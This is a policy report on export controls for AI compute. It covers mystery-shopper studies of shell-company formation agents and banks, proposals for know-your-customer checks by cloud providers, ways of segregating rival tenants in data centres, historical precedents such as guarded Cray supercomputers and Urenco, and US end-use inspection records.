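Settlements and indictments are a poor guide to how ordinary firms treat ordinary enquiries. Researchers can measure this by posing as customers and recording the responses. The largest such experiments tested firms that set up companies for clients, and then banks. Nobody appears to have run one on cloud providers.

### Buying an anonymous company

The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 formation agents (firms that set up companies for clients) in 182 countries. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a shell company, one with no business of its own, to limit liability, cut taxes and keep their affairs confidential. Each email asked the price and which identity documents the agent would need. The researchers published the results as a report in 2012 and a book in 2014, both titled *Global Shell Games*.

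The experiments tested a rule from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering. Under the rule, authorities must be able to find the person who really controls a company. In practice, they can do so only if the agent who set up the company asked for identification.

Each agent received one version of the email, chosen at random. In the baseline version the consultant lived in one of eight small, rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked on government procurement. In the terrorism version he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions offered extra money for confidentiality or mentioned FATF penalties. To pass, an agent had to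 ask for a notarised or certified copy of a passport or similar document.

Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. In a separate experiment, American agents left 77% of the emails unanswered, compared with 49% in the international sample. Of the American replies, 41.5% asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. The table gives the international results as percentages of the emails sent.

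| Version of the email | No ID needed | Some ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| Extra payment | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |
| FATF penalties | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |

The terrorism signals cut offers of an anonymous company by more than a third, though one agent offered a terrorism-risk customer anonymity for "an extra $25". The corruption signals did not change the rate of such offers, and agents asked corruption-risk customers for certified documents less often than they asked baseline customers. Both signals lowered the reply rate. Among agents who replied, 37% asked the terrorism-risk customer for certified documents, 33% asked the corruption-risk customer and 34% asked the baseline customer. This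 comparison is weaker because the agents who replied may differ between groups, but it suggests that risk affected whether agents replied more than how carefully they checked.

To test whether the silent agents were discreetly refusing, the team sent them a harmless note under another name, asking whether they were still in business. In the international sample, 91% ignored that too, so most of the silence probably had little to do with risk.

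Mentioning FATF penalties made no significant difference to offers of anonymity. Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, cut them from 11.1% to 7.6% in the American sample, probably because the IRS can punish an American agent, while FATF deals with governments. BIS's power over a data centre in Johor falls between the two. Its officers need Malaysia's cooperation to visit, but it can block the next delivery of chips.

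### Why tax havens did better

The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer would have to approach before one offered a company without requiring identification. It was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. Anonymous companies were about three times as hard to buy in tax havens as in rich countries, although tax havens have the worst reputation for selling them. A later paper by Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), on 1,639 firms in 176 countries, found the same pattern, and also that firms in tax havens responded to mentions of international law.

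Several countries that now host chips did well. No agent in the United Arab Emirates offered a company without identification, and Malaysia ranked just behind the eight countries with clean records. Singapore and Indonesia were near the middle of the table, and Thailand was lower. The ranking is rough because a country needed only 25 emails to be included. At the international sample's average rate of 8.4%, a country with 25 emails would have a clean record by chance about 11% of the time.

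Outside pressure is the most likely reason for the tax havens' lead in customer checks. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the results with a database of financial secrecy laws. By 2010, many offshore centres had stricter laws on paper than the large countries that had pushed them to tighten their rules. Agents in places with stricter laws also checked customers more, although the laws accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in behaviour. This is mildly encouraging for BIS, which is now putting similar pressure on Southeast Asia.

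The United States stood out for practice much weaker than its laws. Only Kenya's agents were more willing to sell an anonymous company than American incorporation services, though American law firms were stricter. The remote access rule exempts American-owned companies, which gives foreign buyers a reason to acquire an American shell company. A supplier who checked only the registration papers might believe the company was American-owned.

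### The second round, and the banks

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. By then governments had spent a decade tightening the rules on company ownership, but the results were no better. The share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a request for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. About a quarter of replies now required no identification. The researchers are cautious about calling this a decline in compliance, because they searched harder for agents the second time and some of the original firms had closed.

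They suggest, as one possible cause, that agents may have come to rely on the public registers of beneficial owners that several governments had opened, instead of asking for passports. A register proves little if it accepts whatever people type, and the British one listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". If agents did rely on such registers, a data centre that verifies a customer by looking it up in a company register would repeat their mistake.

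In the later bank experiment, reported in *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and asked all the world's internationally connected banks for corporate accounts. Some of the companies looked like corruption risks, some like terrorism or tax-evasion risks, and others looked innocuous. Banks must examine risky customers more closely, but they made little or no distinction between the risky companies and the others. The amount of money on offer made no difference either.

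That last result is hard to reconcile with the view that banks knowingly trade risk for profit, since such banks should have preferred the richer customers. Findley and colleagues think habit may be a better explanation, with staff following a standard procedure whoever is asking. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, complained in 2019 that banks' checks too often become "a tick-box process". A data-centre company could easily fall into the same habit and send the same form to an old Thai bank and a month-old company in Kuala Lumpur.

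### What an email cannot test

These experiments measure responses at first contact. In the shell-company study, the researchers withdrew before buying anything, so an agent who seemed careless by email might still have demanded a passport before filing the papers. The researchers reduced this problem by writing again to any agent who had not mentioned documents.

A determined customer, unlike the invented consultants, would have genuine passports ready, belonging to people who had agreed to act as directors, and would not announce that it worked in government procurement in Uzbekistan. A passport proves who somebody is but not that the person controls the company, so an agent who passed the experiment by demanding certified identification might still accept a state-backed buyer with a local stand-in.

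The experiments also do not cover what happens after a customer has signed, for which the bank settlements are better evidence. A formation agent earns a few hundred or a few thousand dollars from a sale, while a data centre may earn millions from one tenant. The data centre's operator can therefore afford a much better check, but it also loses much more if the check turns up something bad.

### Proposals for cloud providers

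Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States make cloud companies check their largest customers as banks do. The check would be required once the total number of operations a customer bought reached a threshold, set at first around the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out the total without looking at customers' data. They would get warnings as a customer reached, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who passed it unchecked.

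A check would cover the customer's incorporation papers, directors, the identity of every beneficial owner and the purpose of the work. The provider would compare these with government registers and, where relevant, look into anyone subletting the computing power from the customer. It would also report warning signs to the government, such as unexplained funding or large data flows to a country of concern.

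A limit on total operations would catch the long rentals that the remote access rule misses. Because bills record hours but not how hard the chips worked, a provider would have to assume peak speed. At that speed, a customer with 333 of Nvidia's B200 chips, the most the rule allows without a licence, would reach 10^25 operations in about five months.

Egan and Heim expected customers to split their orders to avoid checks, as bank customers split cash deposits when American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. To catch this, they suggested that providers compare customer lists using cryptographic methods that reveal only the names the lists share. They wanted official guidance first because such comparisons might conflict with American competition law. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, partly because a provider can cut off a customer's access at any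 time, and recommended restricting only companies on the Entity List. BIS has since gone further with the remote access rule.

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). ("IaaS", or infrastructure as a service, means renting out basic computing capacity.) They would have collected the source of payment and the customer's internet addresses. They would also have had to identify any foreign person who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

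The proposal seems to have stalled. Comments closed in April 2024, and *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, still listed it as unfinished in March 2025. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in FR Tracker, an automated index of federal rules, showed no final version in February 2026. Even if BIS had finished the rule, it would not have covered an independent Malaysian operator such as Aolani, ByteDance's supplier, unless that operator resold an American company's service. The remote access rule does cover such operators but lets them decide how to check customers. If BIS wants to list the documents they must collect, the 2024 text would be a sensible starting point.

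Cloud companies publish little about how they check customers in practice. The best-documented check by a data centre is still the one in the suitcase case, where the operator suggested the customer's disguise.

### What a bank and a cloud provider can see

| Evidence | Bank | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership papers | Whatever the customer supplies, plus public registers | The same |
| Payments | Every payment in and out of the account, usually with the other party's name | Only payments of its own invoices |
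| Contract size | Known if the bank lends against the contract | Known exactly, usually before the service starts |
| Power draw | Not visible | Measured continuously by the provider or its landlord |
| Usage | The payments themselves | Chip-hours, chip type and cluster layout, but normally not the data or code |

The field experiments found the weakness in checks of ownership papers, where neither cloud providers nor colocation landlords have an advantage. Cloud providers do have an advantage in checking a customer's size, which is much harder to lie about than its name. A colocation landlord cannot count chip-hours, but could still detect a large customer from its electricity meter. At the roughly 1.7 kilowatts per chip of a 72-chip rack, 333 B200s draw about 550 kilowatts before cooling.

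Providers deliberately limit what they can see of customers' work. Many promise not to look at it, and some sell "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even while the chips process it. Egan and Heim think the number of chips, how they are connected and the hours used are enough to prompt further questions.

Banks can see more of a customer's funding than cloud providers can. In the Gatekeeper smuggling case, for example, a bank could see the Hong Kong funds that were hidden from the seller. A cloud provider could narrow this gap by asking new customers for bank statements or loan agreements, which would show whether a Chinese company was supplying the money.

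### Few customers, and the companies in between

Egan and Heim's best argument for the scheme is that very few customers would need a deep check. An order large enough for frontier training normally goes through a sales team, and most customers would be far above or far below the limit.

The number of customers to check would be small even at the remote access rule's much lower threshold of about 760 H100s. If all the world's rentable chips, about 9 million H100-equivalents by Cassia King's upper estimate, were rented in blocks of exactly that size, there would be about 12,000 customers to check. Four employees at HSBC's American arm once had to review more alerts than that every month. The real number of customers must be much smaller, because many rentals are far bigger than the threshold and many are below it.

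Resellers complicate the count because one contract may hide any number of users. But a reseller with 10,000 B200s can have at most 30 customers above the threshold at one time, and a provider could read 30 contracts in a few days. The method works if the reseller shares its customer list and the provider confirms the names with the customers, but it fails if the reseller exists to hide one of them.

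Newly formed intermediaries are harder to check because they have no history to examine. An alarm based on sudden growth would flag both Megaspeed and Aolani. A chip supplier with a few dozen large buyers can investigate every such alarm, unlike a bank with millions of accounts. It could ask who paid for the machines, who has a claim on them if the buyer defaults and which customer has signed up to use them. Egan and Heim also suggest spot checks by government investigators, which are practical only because there are so few large customers.

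Although few customers need a large cluster, each needs only one careless or dishonest operator to get it. Suppose 20 operators in a region could host such a cluster, and each had the formation agents' 8.4% chance of failing to ask for identification. The chance that at least one would fail is 83%, or 55% at the tax havens' lower rate. Data-centre operators may well be more careful than formation agents, but nobody has measured this.

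BIS or a host government could test operators' customer checks by sending them fake customers. A researcher posing as the agent of a new Kuala Lumpur company could ask each operator for 400 chips and record which operators demanded the shareholder records of the company's offshore parent. A region with a few dozen operators is too small to give precise percentages, and the researcher might be exposed in the meetings that a large deal involves. But the purpose would be to identify the operators that don't ask for the records, and the first few emails would probably be enough for that.

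## Keeping rival customers apart on one site

A data centre that has checked its customers still has to keep them off one another's machines. It does this through site segregation, which means separating each customer group's hardware, networks, staff and records. Banks that rent space in the same building already expect this. Compute controls make segregation harder, because the operator has to convince an outsider that a Chinese-headquartered tenant in one hall cannot use the chips in the next.

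Segregation only enforces the operator's earlier decision about which side a customer belongs on. The Kuala Lumpur company in the suitcase case would have gone on the unrestricted side, where the locks and firewalls would have protected its work as well as everyone else's.

### Six layers of separation

BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* lists the terms for operators seeking approved status to run trusted data centres abroad under the January 2025 framework. BIS rescinded most of that framework in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, but the list is still a good guide to what segregation involves.

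The outermost layer is a separate building, hall or cage (a locked steel enclosure around one tenant's racks). It stops people from plugging into, swapping or carrying off machines. The 2025 terms allowed no windows in server areas and required either round-the-clock patrols or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response. A visitor can check the separation in an afternoon by counting racks and comparing them with the floor plan and door records. Physical barriers fail when someone with a valid pass, such as a contractor, misuses it while nobody is watching. They matter least for renting, since remote customers never come to the building.

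Separate networks stop a customer in one hall from logging in to servers in the other, or from running one job across both. The strong version gives each side its own switches and cables. The cheaper version sends both sides' traffic through the same equipment and separates it with software settings, so one wrong setting can join them. Even halls with separate equipment may share a maintenance network, which technicians use to restart and reinstall servers remotely. An outsider can check the separation by tracing the cables and trying to connect from one side to the other, but this only shows that the networks were separate at the time of the test, because an administrator can change the settings afterwards.

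BIS set stricter network terms for the parameters of the most advanced models. Operators had to store the parameters on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how much data could leave through any connection that reached them. If someone could extract the whole model through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a few defined functions. For a 500-gigabyte model, that threshold is about 250 kilobits per second, far slower than an ordinary office connection.

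Administrators can undo most of this, because they create the accounts and change the settings. Under the 2025 terms, operators had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country, or for a company on the Entity List. People who had worked for other companies headquartered in those countries needed extra vetting, which would probably rule out or delay a good many experienced engineers in Johor. This layer fails when the same few people cover the night shift on both sides, or when a manager tells a subordinate to help a colleague across the barrier. An outsider can compare each side's list of administrator accounts with the payroll and shift rota to find anyone who is on both lists and so could connect the two sides.

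If each tenant encrypts its data and holds its own keys, a technician who steals a drive from the next hall cannot read the data on it. This protection fails if the operator or a parent company keeps copies of the keys. An outsider can check for such copies by asking the operator to cancel a key and seeing whether the machines can still read the data. But encryption does not stop anybody from using a chip, and it can hinder enforcement, since nobody can inspect the work of a tenant who holds the only keys.

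Logs record who logged in, from where and on which chips. They don't block anyone, but they may deter people who expect somebody to read them. An administrator can edit or delete logs, as ZTE deleted records before accountants working for its lawyers could see them. Operators can guard against this by sending an outsider a copy of each entry as the machines write it, so that a later change to the original won't match the copy. Alternatively, an outsider can compare the logs with the electricity meter. If a hall draws ten megawatts while its logs show idle chips, somebody is using it without the logs recording it.

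Controls can easily miss chips that move through repairs and spare parts. Chips in large clusters fail all the time, so failed units constantly leave the site and replacements arrive. If 2% of the chips in a 36,000-chip cluster failed each year, 720 would leave the site, more than twice the 333 B200s a customer can rent without a licence. A working chip can leave with a "faulty" label, and a spare bought for one hall can end up in the other. The 2025 terms required operators to count the chips at each site every six months, including those lost to damage, failure, relocation or resale. Operators also had to keep custody records for shipments, report thefts within 30 days and dispose of old chips in a way that others could verify. An outsider can match the serial numbers that running machines report electronically against the purchase orders and the manufacturer's record of returned units.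 Prosecutors say Supermicro's "fixer" moved stickers with a hair dryer, so checking stickers is not enough.

An outside assessor accredited by the American government had to attest to the site's cybersecurity each year, so a 90-day training run could start and finish between two attestations.

BIS also used the terms to look into ownership, which physical barriers can't reveal, by requiring operators to report shares or debts held by anyone headquartered in China or another D:5 country. Speedmatrix's pledge of its equipment to Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, resembles the kind of debt BIS had in mind. Apex might still have fallen outside the clause, which referred to where the creditor was headquartered and did not mention its ultimate parent.

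### Why the new rule pushes operators to separate

The remote access rule treats linked sites as one data centre. Read literally, it requires a licence for every advanced chip bound for that data centre once Chinese-headquartered customers there rent more than the threshold, even if the chip is for a Thai bank. A few Chinese tenants can therefore delay deliveries for all the other customers.

Suppose an operator has four networked sites in Johor and rents 100 B200s at each to Chinese-headquartered customers. If BIS adds the customers together, the total of 400 chips is over the threshold, and the next delivery to any of the four sites needs a licence. The operator could move all 400 chips into one building with no working link to the other sites, and then only deliveries to that building would need a licence. Or it could leave the customers where they are and cut the links between all four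 sites. Each site would then supply 100 chips, and none would need a licence.

The first option is what segregation is supposed to achieve. The second lowers BIS's count without taking any chips away from the Chinese customers. A customer with space at all four sites could also try to reconnect them itself. An operator that wants to keep its customers and avoid paperwork has good reason to prefer the second option. Cages will not help much under either option, because the threshold applies to a whole data centre.

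It is also unclear how much two sites can share before they count as linked, for example whether a common help desk and billing system would be enough. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting to BIS on both the threshold and the method of adding sites together.

### Supercomputers under guard

In the 1980s the American company Cray built some of the world's fastest computers, and Washington worried that foreign buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons. India wanted one to forecast the monsoon, and its weather centre, NCMRWF, records that it dedicated a single-processor Cray X-MP on 25 March 1989. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the sale came with strict conditions and that the machine stayed under direct American security until 1994. *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (Arquilla, 1996) describes the usual precaution of the time, in which the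 manufacturer's American technicians ran the computer in a segregated building that the buyer could not enter or control, and the buyer received only the results.

Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites an Indian press report of May 1992 that guards turned away engineers who wanted to use the weather computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray pointed to the episode as proof that its safeguards worked. It is fairly good evidence, because the complaint came from the Indian side, but it doesn't show whether anyone ran weapons calculations disguised as weather research. A forecaster in Hong Kong later remarked that a computer able to model the atmosphere could model anything, including a nuclear bomb.

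India had also ordered a second Cray, a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years about how to safeguard it, and in December 1992 India gave up waiting. By then it had spent $10 million building its own computer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available machines. Auerbach reports that the newest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had tried to buy. An arms-control campaigner said this vindicated the policy, since India had at least had to build its own computer, while a Cray official said that Washington had created a competitor.

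The 28-fold figure probably overstates what India gained. Martin and Raghuram quote an engineer who had adapted the weather programs for the Param and found its results inexact and its performance unstable. The engineer worked for Cray's new owner by then, and the head of the Param programme disputed the account. But India's main nuclear research centre was planning to buy a Cray in 1996. Host countries considering replacing Nvidia chips with Chinese ones might likewise get a usable substitute that some of their customers would rather not have.

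The Hong Kong Observatory bought a Cray around 1999, two years after Hong Kong's return to China. Tech Monitor reports that the American government insisted on a glazed enclosure, cameras running 24 hours a day and access limited to a handful of officers with security clearance. One of the observatory's senior forecasters could see the machine but not use it.

Most buyers never had guards. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out a standard plan under which the buyer's own security staff had to watch the system around the clock, change passwords at unpredictable intervals, remove programs that broke the licence conditions and keep usage logs for two years. Nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the machine, in person or remotely, without American permission. The buyer promised to let American officials inspect the building, programs and logs at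 short notice. BIS asked most commercial buyers only for a signed certificate.

BIS was controlling remote access to individual computers years before its 2009 letter on the cloud. Under its *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, exporters had to name any remote users and their location, and BIS could demand a separate signed plan for each remote site. BIS also counted a buyer's existing machine together with the new one. About 90% of licences for the countries of most concern received the standard plan, so BIS can hardly have tailored its terms to each buyer's risks. Its regulations still required such plans in August 2026.

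The standard plan's definition of "computational access" would still be useful. BIS defined it as the ability to create, load or run a program, and excluded looking up stored data or entering transactions into an approved program. The same distinction separates customers who rent bare servers from those who type questions into a finished chatbot, and only the first group could train a model.

In October 1995 President Clinton relaxed the controls. Arquilla notes that the new policy did not require on-site American staff even for the most powerful machines. The chairman of the Senate Subcommittee on International Security, Proliferation, and Federal Services said at a hearing that the number of licences then fell by almost 90%, and that the Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained American supercomputers. This looks like more a failure of licensing than of segregation, since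 a safeguard plan binds only a buyer who needs a licence.

### Centrifuges the host does not own

Urenco, which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands created by treaty, runs a uranium enrichment plant in New Mexico and protects its equipment there from the host country. Such plants are often called black boxes because the host gets enriched uranium without learning how to build a centrifuge. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported that a separate company, half-owned by Urenco and half by the French firm Areva, controlled all the classified know-how, so Urenco itself did not hold the designs.

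American officials can still enter the plant. A commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses it, toured the centrifuge halls and the building where workers assemble the machines, according to Urenco (2024). The NRC (2026) also scheduled a closed meeting with the company that May about information security in the plant's classified areas. Seeing a row of casings does not reveal how to make what is inside, so a host's inspectors can confirm what a plant is doing without learning its secrets. Data centres could work the same way, and inspectors could count chips and read meters without opening customers' files.

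Centrifuge secrets leaked in Europe through an employee. In the mid-1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the Urenco project and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, and his network later supplied Libya.

Disputes can also arise over how a secure plant's output is used. The 1992 agreement that allowed the New Mexico plant restricts the technology, and the nuclear material it produces, to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". Garvey (2012), in *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, a legal memo for a congressman, considers a federal power company that bought Urenco's services for reactors able to make tritium, a gas used in American warheads. Using Urenco's uranium to make tritium in those reactors would break the agreement on a broad reading, but not on a narrow one, because tritium falls outside the agreement's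 definition of special nuclear material. The agreement requires the governments only to "consult" about such disputes. The US Energy Department avoided the problem by maintaining that only American uranium enriched with American technology could be used to make tritium.

An approved company in an approved hall could lawfully train a model and then transfer the parameters to a Chinese customer. The remote access rule covers compute supplied "to or for" Chinese-headquartered companies, so it may cover training done at the customer's request. It is less likely to apply if the company trained the model for itself and sold it later.

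Urenco's three partner governments also restrain one another. Britain has asked the company to support its military enrichment programme, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) suggests that the other partners would be unlikely to approve military production in a Urenco plant. A co-owner with a veto is a cheap safeguard that needs no inspectors. An American shareholder in a foreign data centre might provide the same safeguard if its stake came with a veto.

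### TikTok's Project Texas

TikTok's attempt to wall off its American users' data is a well-documented recent case, although it separated data rather than chips. American officials feared that ByteDance staff in China could see the data. Under Project Texas, the company moved the data to servers run by Oracle and in July 2022 created a separate subsidiary for the employees who handled it. Lawfare describes a plan in which CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment, would vet the subsidiary's directors, the directors would report to CFIUS instead of ByteDance, and Oracle would oversee data going in and out.

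The barrier was incomplete from early on. BuzzFeed News spoke to seven current and former employees for *Inside Project Texas, TikTok's Big Answer To US Lawmakers' China Fears*, which reported that the new American team still answered to executives in China. Patrick Spaulding Ryan, who led TikTok's security compliance until June 2022, told Fortune (2024) that ByteDance had kept control of the messaging and project software TikTok's employees used. Staff routinely shared user data on it while testing and fixing the app. Ryan said the real way in was through employees, not the "front door that everyone is looking at."

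Ryan left a month before the subsidiary existed, so this account mostly describes the problem TikTok was trying to fix. According to the Washington Examiner's *Chinese parent company still accessing US TikTok user data and tweaking algorithm*, the Wall Street Journal later reported a similar problem, with employees bypassing the Project Texas channels and sending unsecured data to other parts of TikTok and to ByteDance. Managers sometimes told them to do it, according to a passage of the Journal's report in Social Media Today.

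TikTok denied similar claims by former employees in a long post on X, Information Age reports. Ryan could not point to specific cases of American data passing through some of the project tools, and a TikTok spokesperson told Fortune in April 2024 that the company was still isolating the data. So it seems nobody ever tested the finished barrier. But TikTok needed more than 21 months to separate two groups of its own employees, which gives little reason to expect an operator to separate rival customers by February.

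ByteDance confirmed that employees had looked at journalists' data during an internal investigation, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*. TikTok called such incidents breaches of policy. American policymakers cared more about whether access was possible than about how often it happened, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban.

Compute should leak more slowly than data. An employee can paste a spreadsheet into a chat message, but sharing chips means handing over a login or running the job, and either leaves traces in the logs and on the meter. The motive to share may also be weaker, because a data centre and its Chinese tenant usually have different owners, whereas TikTok's staff passed data to ByteDance colleagues whose help they needed. The data centre's position looks more like TikTok's when the tenant has paid for the machines,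 as Apex may have done at Megaspeed.

### The Gulf sites

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and announced a binding assurance agreement developed with the American and Emirati governments. The companies do not appear to have published its text, so outsiders cannot tell which layers it covers or who checks compliance.

G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, and built its Emirati data centres with Western hardware to avoid Chinese back doors. The computing area is physically separate and uses encryption that meets FIPS 140-2. This is a general American government standard for encryption equipment, though Semafor calls it military-level, and meeting it does not show who holds the keys.

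G42 has in effect chosen to serve one side. Chinese cloud companies still operate in the Gulf, so rival customers there are separated mostly by company rather than by hall within one building. This is easier to police than a mixed site in Johor, but it means the Gulf offers little evidence on whether a mixed site can work.

American chips at G42 will operate within what G42 calls its Regulated Technology Environment, a secure framework it developed under guidance from both governments. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* reports that a system to verify where the hardware is, who physically controls it and whether its use is authorised is still at the planning stage. It adds that the existing controls draw on the principles of the same American security catalogue BIS used in its 2025 terms. Following a catalogue's principles is a looser commitment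 than the annual outside attestation in those terms. Neither account identifies an independent auditor.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, the Saudi company (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor but the department did not publish. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), officials have been applying many of the 2025 framework's conditions case by case, so the Gulf licences may well contain something like the six layers. Much less is public about Humain's sites than about G42's.

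The approvals set a maximum number of chips, and there seems to be no public count of how many had been delivered under them by late 2026. That maximum is also small compared with what is planned. G42 says its approval will speed up Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster it is building for OpenAI inside the five-gigawatt campus. At 1.7 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would use about 60 megawatts before cooling, or 6% of the cluster's one gigawatt. BIS will have to decide on the next several hundred thousand chips before it has learned much from monitoring these.

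### Guards, signatures and the cost of being there

An outsider was always present at India's Cray weather supercomputer, and Urenco, which has the most to lose from a leak, runs the New Mexico plant itself. The standard supercomputer plan relied on the buyer's signed commitments and staff, backed by the possibility of a visit. The Hong Kong machine had cameras and cleared officers, but most of the officers were presumably the observatory's own staff. Under Project Texas, Oracle monitored the data that passed through the approved gateway, but the arrangement relied on TikTok's assurances about the chat software. At the Gulf sites, the public evidence consists mainly of G42's own statements and a promise of monitoring by BIS.

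The guarded sites have the better record, though a breach there would be less likely to become public than one at a company with thousands of former employees. They were also simpler. The weather Cray had one processor and one approved purpose, so a guard could turn away an aircraft engineer at the door. A guard in a hall of 35,000 chips would see nothing unusual while a restricted customer trained a model remotely from Shanghai. Today the on-site monitor should be an engineer with read-only access to the administrator accounts, the job schedule and the power meters.

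Cost is not much of an obstacle for large sites. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five engineers, allowing for leave, so two posts take ten. At $200,000 each, they would cost $2 million a year. At the price ByteDance's supplier was paying, 35,000 chips cost about $2.4 billion, so the engineers would add less than 0.1% a year. At the licence threshold of 333 B200s, the same ten engineers would cost almost 9% of the hardware's price every year, so operators of smaller sites would probably have to share them.

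Host governments may find such guarding harder to accept than operators do. Indian newspapers called the guarding of the weather computer "American highhandedness", and India put up with it for about five years while building its own computer, which no outsider could guard.

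## What inspections have found

Most data centres have no permanent outside monitor, so American officials have to visit to find out whether the chips are still there. BIS does this through end-use checks. A pre-licence check tests whether the buyer is genuine before BIS decides on an export, and a post-shipment verification tests whether delivered goods are where the buyer said they would be.

Companies normally know about an inspection in advance. A BIS specialist picks a shipment from customs and licensing records and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, usually posted to an American embassy or consulate, then arranges the visit, goes to the shipment's final destination and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the buyer is using the goods as the rules require, and "unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a breach. "Unverified" means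 the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or had no office at its address.

### How many checks, and how many bad results

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of them, or roughly 1,620. The year before, those officers did just over 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress. According to the same bill, there were only 11 such officers in 2025, and dozens of countries had none assigned.

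That is nearly 150 checks per officer per year, or about three a week, often in different countries. At that pace, an officer has time to find an address and count boxes, but not to spend several days in a server hall.

Only 54 of the 1,840 checks came before shipment, or about one for every 565 of the roughly 30,500 licence applications BIS processed in 2025. For AI chips, more of the checks should come before shipment. In the Supermicro case, a visit before delivery might have shown that the halls in the allegedly false leases did not exist. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and Singapore gives BIS a chance to visit before chips are shipped. The average application took 62 days in 2025, which is long enough for a visit.

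BIS does not appear to publish the share of all its checks that had bad results. But a 2025 law requires it to report to Congress every year on end-use checks involving blacklisted companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. The best substitute for an overall figure is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers 676 checks that BIS linked mainly to Russia or Belarus.

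| Fiscal year | Checks | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 174 | 143 | 2 | 29 |
| 2023 | 502 | 401 | 36 | 65 |

About 6% of the checks were unfavourable and 14% unverified. BIS told the auditors that the combined rate of almost 20% showed that the checks worked. They did find companies that nobody should be supplying, but the specialists had tried to pick risky shipments, so the rate cannot be generalised to all exports. It may also be too low, because a warehouse full of convincing dummy servers would get a favourable rating.

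Blue Lantern, the State Department's similar programme for weapons, gets worse results. More than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. The share fell to just under a third in 2025, according to the law firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The two agencies choose their cases differently and may not define a bad result the same way, so the higher rate does not prove that arms buyers cheat more. But the State Department also checks buyers before it grants a licence and again before the goods leave, when a bad result can still stop the sale.

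### What the auditors found in the files

The inspector general's staff interviewed the eight specialists who chose the Russia-related checks. The specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand, often in spreadsheets. One looked back 12 months and another five years. Most did not know about or use the official guidance on which shipments to target, and none had done a risk assessment. A senior BIS official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack".

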